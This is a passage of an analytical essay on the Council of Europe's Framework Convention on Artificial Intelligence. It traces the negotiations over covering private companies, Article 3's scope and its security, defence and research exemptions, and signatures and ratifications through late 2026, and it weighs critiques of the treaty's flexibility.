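In February, the CAI published the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Like the 2022 draft, it covered companies as well as public bodies, but it placed most duties on states. For instance, states would have to ensure that AI in areas such as housing, employment and finance was compatible with any human rights duties the law already placed on companies.

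On 7 July Schneider and the secretariat issued the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which no longer included the words about public and private actors. Stoyanova takes this as the point at which the drafters gave up regulating companies directly, but that may be too definite. The new article applied to any AI system that could interfere with human rights, without specifying whose system it was, and very similar wording returned in December as the broadest of three options. The drafters seem instead to have been putting off the argument in July.

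The negotiations weakened individual rights more clearly. By July 2023, a duty on states to provide "effective procedural guarantees" had replaced the right to human review of decisions. The right to know that one is dealing with a machine was still in place in July, but the final text reduces it to a duty on states as well.

By December the delegates had been through the text twice and still had not agreed on companies. The Council of Europe's draft of 18 December set out the choices:

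- Option A applied the treaty to all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them. For private entities, states would take "appropriate steps".
- Option C began as broadly as Option A, but a later chapter would require states only to "take steps to address progressively" the risks from private entities.

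The committee met from 23 to 26 January 2024 and deadlocked over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, the Commission offered an "opt-out", under which the treaty would cover companies unless a state declared otherwise. A government could still exempt its companies under this proposal, but it would have to do so publicly.

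Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs (2024), wrote that the Europeans wanted the country with the leading AI companies in the treaty, but feared that letting it exempt those companies would defeat the purpose. When the last round began on 11 March, over 90 organisations were calling on the negotiators to cover companies and security authorities, Müller reported in *The Council of Europe’s Convention on AI*. The CAI finished the text on 14 March, and the Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, announced it the next day.

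The compromise on companies was closest to Option C, but in firmer language. States "shall address" the risks from private actors, whereas under the December draft they would only have taken steps to do so progressively. The Americans had avoided automatic coverage of companies, while the Europeans had ensured that no state could join the treaty and ignore the private sector.

### What Article 3 requires

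The compromise is in Article 3, which defines the treaty's scope. Its first part applies the whole treaty to public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. If a tax office hires a company to run its fraud detection, the state answers for the company's system as it would for its own. Stoyanova points out that this largely follows the general law on when a state is responsible for someone else's conduct. Countries differ on what counts as a public function, so there will be disputes over borderline cases.

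A state must address the risks and impacts of AI activities by all other private actors "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the treaty. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, as Norway chose to do, or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, but can change it later.

Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish the second choice from the first. In the Explanatory Report, the treaty's official commentary, the drafters wrote that the duty binds every party but "does not necessarily require additional legislation". Administrative and even voluntary measures may be enough. Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, complain that neither the treaty nor the report explains what would count as appropriate. On this wording, the United States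 could plausibly have pointed to the commitments its companies had already made to the White House as appropriate measures.

Stoyanova argues, more hopefully, that the duty resembles states' duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect people from harm by private parties, if necessary before it happens. The Strasbourg court has developed extensive case law on that older duty, and the AI treaty's principles could help it decide what protection from AI should mean. This argument is persuasive for states under that court, but they already have the older duty. It does not apply to the United States, so the vaguer half of Article 3 is likely to matter least where many of the largest AI companies are.

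The rest of the article contains the exemptions, which changed a good deal during the talks.

| Text | National security | National defence | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised zero draft, January 2023 | No exemption | Excluded | No exemption |
| Working draft, July 2023 | No general exemption; limits on the principles only where existing law allowed them | No general exemption; same limits | Excluded, unless testing or use could interfere with rights |
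| Draft of December 2023 | Four competing versions of an exemption | Exclusion proposed | Competing exemptions, and a proposal to keep research in |
| Final text, March 2024 | States need not apply the treaty | Excluded | Excluded until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights |

CAHAI had left open whether the treaty should cover intelligence services. Under the security exemption, governments need not apply the treaty to these services' security work, though they are still supposed to respect international human rights law and their own democratic institutions in doing it. The exemption depends on the purpose of an activity, so it also covers companies that do security work. Most of the versions proposed in December were limited to "essential" security interests, but the final text omits that word.

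Babická and Giacomin contrast this with the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a state may restrict privacy or free expression for security reasons only if the law provides for the restriction and it is necessary in a democratic society. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) records that NGOs had proposed much the same test for the AI treaty in September 2023. The test would have let security services keep secrets but required governments to justify each restriction.

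The Council of Europe's statute always made it unlikely that the treaty would cover defence. In 2022, Japan doubted that military and civilian uses could be sharply separated while a system was still being designed. The final text leaves each state to resolve that difficulty. The research exemption is narrower, since tests that could interfere with people's rights remain covered. Babická and Giacomin object that it still removes an early check, so developers may build a system that violates rights by design before the treaty applies to it. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for security and most private activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness.

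## Adoption, signature and ratification, May 2024 to December 2026

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024, two months after the CAI finished the text. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reproduces the announcement, which presented the Convention as a treaty that covers the whole life cycle of AI systems and that countries outside Europe could also join. The Convention opened for signature on 5 September at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed that day. Marija Pejčinović Burić, the Secretary General, called the treaty "a strong and balanced text", according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024).

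Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported that other commentators complained of loopholes and a lack of enforcement mechanisms. The loopholes are mainly in Article 3, which defines the treaty's scope, while the complaint about enforcement concerns the rest of the treaty.

### What the Convention requires

The final text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. As CAHAI had wanted, the definition does not depend on any particular technique. Most of the main articles require each state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose laws already meet the standard does not have to change them.

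The Council of Europe treaty has seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Some bind states more firmly than others. States must have measures to ensure accountability for harm to human rights, but they need to promote reliability only "as appropriate". On safe innovation, the treaty only calls on states to let developers test systems in controlled settings under official supervision.

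As part of their duty to provide remedies, states must ensure that AI systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented. People affected by a decision must be able to get enough information to contest it, and to complain to a competent authority. But states must provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations already require them, so a state that has accepted fewer human rights treaties may have to provide less. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system is weaker still, since states need only "seek to ensure" it.

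States must also identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must do this repeatedly throughout a system's life, keep records and, "where appropriate", require testing before first use and after major changes. CAHAI had singled out social scoring and some biometric systems as candidates for a ban, but the final text does not name any specific practice. Each state must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, and may conclude that none is needed.

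These provisions would address much of what went wrong in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Kleijssen blamed on a lack of testing and human oversight. A state bound by the treaty would have to assess how a system like the one involved affects people's rights, monitor it, and give the families enough information to challenge its decisions. But the provisions don't guarantee a human reviewer, and a government could still argue that testing was not "appropriate".

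Each state must have at least one independent domestic body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. Internationally, the treaty relies on a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that have joined. Each party has to report to it within two years, and periodically afterward, on what it has done about public authorities and private companies. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, propose amendments and hold public hearings.

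It cannot order a state to do anything. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, and the Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. No international body can therefore make a final ruling on what "appropriate" means. The critics were right about enforcement between states, and much will depend on the national oversight bodies and courts.

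The EU obtained the disconnection clause it had asked for in 2022, on condition that its use does not undermine the treaty's purpose.

### Who signed

The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories to the Council of Europe convention as of October 2026:

| Date of signature | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States |
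| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania |

By October 2026, five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the treaty had signed it. The other six were Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 had signed, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states, none of which had signed separately. In a leaflet from mid-2026, the Council of Europe advertises "21 signatories including all G7 members", but the G7 claim is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and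 Italy.

The compromise on private companies achieved its immediate aim. All five states that had threatened not to sign, including the United States, have now signed the treaty, but none has ratified it.

### The United States after the change of government

The Biden administration signed the treaty four months before it left office. In November 2025 Hoxtell, citing an interview, judged it "highly unlikely" that the United States would ratify under President Trump, and the government's announcements since then support that judgment.

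In a memorandum published in January in the Federal Register (2026), Trump withdrew the United States from a long list of international bodies, including the Venice Commission, whose findings on the Dutch scandal Kleijssen had cited. A month later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, the White House official Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people.

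A State Department official took a slightly softer position in June. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the government opposes global standards but supports cooperation among "likeminded nations". Biden's negotiators had also seen the treaty as an agreement among like-minded democracies, so the two administrations disagree more about whether to accept binding rules than about whom to work with.

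These statements concern AI governance in general, and the American signature was still in place in October 2026. A later government could pursue ratification. The United States signed the Budapest Convention the day it opened for signature in 2001 and ratified it in 2006.

### Two ratifications out of five

Two signatories have ratified the treaty, which enters into force once five have done so, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe.

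The EU was the first to ratify the convention. The European Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, and the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified on 15 May 2026, during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău. The EU counts as one of the five ratifications needed for the convention to enter into force, however many states it represents. It doesn't count towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because it is not a member.

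Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first member state to ratify, on 28 October 2026, according to the October list in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The treaty therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states. Those two will probably have to come from outside the EU, where 14 member states have signed but not yet ratified.

The Treaty Office has announced no further ratification since. The AI treaty does not appear in the November list in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), nor was it in the news on the front page of the Council's treaty site in early December.

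After the fifth ratification, three full months must pass before the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if three more states ratified it before the end of December 2026, it could not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

Some websites have already announced the treaty's entry into force. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), as updated in August 2025, gave the date as 1 November 2025 and listed the UK, France, Norway and Moldova among the states that had ratified the treaty. None of the four had ratified it a year later, and France has not signed in its own name.

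The delay also keeps new countries from joining. Only the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the non-member states that negotiated the treaty can sign it. The Committee of Ministers cannot invite others, such as Ghana and Ecuador, to join until the treaty is in force.

Ratification can take years even when a government supports it, as in Switzerland. Switzerland provided the chair of the negotiations, and its government decided to ratify on 12 February 2025, six weeks before signing. But the country has no general law on AI. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials from three departments are still drafting a bill with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The government plans to consult the public on the bill in spring 2027, before it goes to parliament.

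The treaty's flexibility may be part of the reason ratification has been slow. It sets goals and leaves each government to decide how to meet them in each field. Switzerland wants to change the law sector by sector where it can, limit general rules to matters central to fundamental rights, and use guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments for the rest. In October 2026 it published a guide to help companies and associations write their own codes of conduct. Even the EU, which had already adopted its AI Act, took twenty months from signature to ratification. Bosnia and Herzegovina took less than eleven months, and ratified two unrelated conventions on the same day.

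So far, the AI treaty is not taking unusually long to enter into force. The Budapest Convention, which had the same ratification threshold, took about two years and seven months. To match that, the AI treaty would have to take effect in April 2027, which would require three ratifications by the end of December 2026.

### Three declarations on private companies

When they signed, Norway and Ukraine declared how they would deal with private companies, and the EU did the same when it ratified. Norway used a one-sentence declaration to choose the stronger option in Article 3, which is to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies.

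The EU made the same choice, but "through the implementation of" the AI Act, adding that other EU laws may also contribute. This gives companies a definite set of rules, most of which companies in the EU must follow anyway. It also assumes that the Act covers everything in the treaty. Hoxtell describes the Act as largely a tool for regulating a market and the treaty as a legal foundation based on rights, so the two may not always match. For example, a system that the Act regulates only lightly might violate a person's rights.

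Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not name any. Its declaration otherwise repeats Article 3 almost word for word. If this is acceptable, a state can meet the duty to declare without saying what it will do. The first details would then come in its report to the Conference of the Parties, up to two years after it joins. Bosnia and Herzegovina also had to choose when it ratified, but the Treaty Office's short notice does not include its choice.

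### HUDERIA and the new committee

After Vilnius, the CAI turned to HUDERIA, its impact assessment method, and published it in November 2024 as a voluntary tool separate from the treaty.

HUDERIA gives people a procedure for meeting the treaty's general duty to manage risk. They examine where and how a system will be used, evaluate its effects on rights and democratic institutions, then document and reduce the risks. Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain, who succeeded Schneider as the CAI's chair in September 2024, acknowledged on the committee's Council of Europe page that other methods for assessing human rights risks already existed. He thought HUDERIA added value by covering democracy and the rule of law, and by combining technical questions with the social setting of a system.

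The Council of Europe developed the method with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, and tested it with member and observer states. In June 2025 about 100 people from 30 countries attended a training course called the HUDERIA Academy. Any state can use the method, even one that has not signed the treaty, so it can have some effect before the treaty does. Hoxtell expected it to make national practice more consistent, but warned that its flexibility could lead states to apply it differently. Hoxtell also doubted that funding for the training was secure.

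The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025. Its successor is the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET). People Hoxtell interviewed before the change expected the new committee to continue the training, promote the treaty and reopen negotiations if the treaty needed changes. They also expected the CAI's observers to keep their places.

### Is a flexible treaty worth having?

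In a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin, Hoxtell assessed the treaty's durability, effectiveness and democratic quality, and rated it highest on durability. Since the treaty sets out principles and does not mention particular technologies, governments should not have to amend it whenever AI changes. The Budapest Convention has lasted for similar reasons. Hoxtell was less sure about the politics, because governments had become more interested in competitiveness and security than in binding rules. The Council of Europe was also short of money after expelling Russia.

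Hoxtell argues that concessions to the United States over companies and to the EU over national security made the treaty less effective. American officials had opposed the national security exemption because they wanted to make it harder for repressive governments to join. Hoxtell also expects uneven results, because small states may lack the means to build proper oversight bodies and some larger ones may do the minimum. The treaty creates no new rights, though judges can use it when they apply existing ones to AI.

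The verdict on democratic quality is mixed. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations, few countries from the global South did, and NGOs could not join the drafting. Hoxtell sees a chance to do better in the Conference of the Parties, which must agree on its rules by consensus within a year of the treaty entering into force. The first states to ratify will therefore have a large say in how much governments disclose and whether NGOs can scrutinise them. But demanding too much disclosure may deter other states from joining.

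Most of this is convincing, but the study goes too far where it describes the treaty as excluding private companies altogether. Innovation News Network's *Council of Europe*, an article sympathetic to the treaty, argues that it addresses both the public and the private sector and is flexible only about how states regulate the private sector. Article 3 supports that reading, although Ukraine's declaration shows how little detail a government may have to give about what it will do.

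Defenders also reply that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. Schneider argued in 2024 that AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible", with room for states to fit the obligations into their own legal systems. Defenders can answer the objection that the treaty adds no rights by saying that it was never meant to. EuroDIG's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI and Guidance* (2025), which covers a session with Hernández Ramos, presented the treaty as a way to complement existing human rights standards and close gaps opened by new technology.

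Schneider's argument is reasonable, but it depends on states joining. The negotiators gave up detail to attract wide membership, but so far no state outside Europe has ratified.

### Kleijssen since the adoption

Kleijssen has continued to speak about the treaty as a consultant and adviser to ALLAI. RAILS, a society for robotics and AI law, announced him and four academics as speakers at a webinar on the "making of" the Convention and its effectiveness.

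In 2025 Kleijssen spoke at a Swiss cybersecurity conference. The abstract of his talk, in Swiss Cyber Storm's *AI and Human Rights* (2025), says that the EU, UNESCO and the OECD sometimes seem to overshadow the Council of Europe on AI, but that the Council "is setting binding legal standards on a global level". This was premature, because nobody had ratified the treaty in 2025 and it was not yet binding.

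The abstract supports the claim with his two old models, the Budapest Convention and Convention 108. It describes the Budapest Convention as having seventy parties "from all continents" and as the only international treaty on cybercrime, although the UN General Assembly had already adopted another in December 2024. Convention 108 has 55 parties, the same number CAHAI counted in 2021, although about twenty other countries regularly take part in its committee's work.

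Neither notice includes Kleijssen's opinion of the final text. The text lets governments choose weaker measures for private companies than the safeguards he had called for in Leiden.
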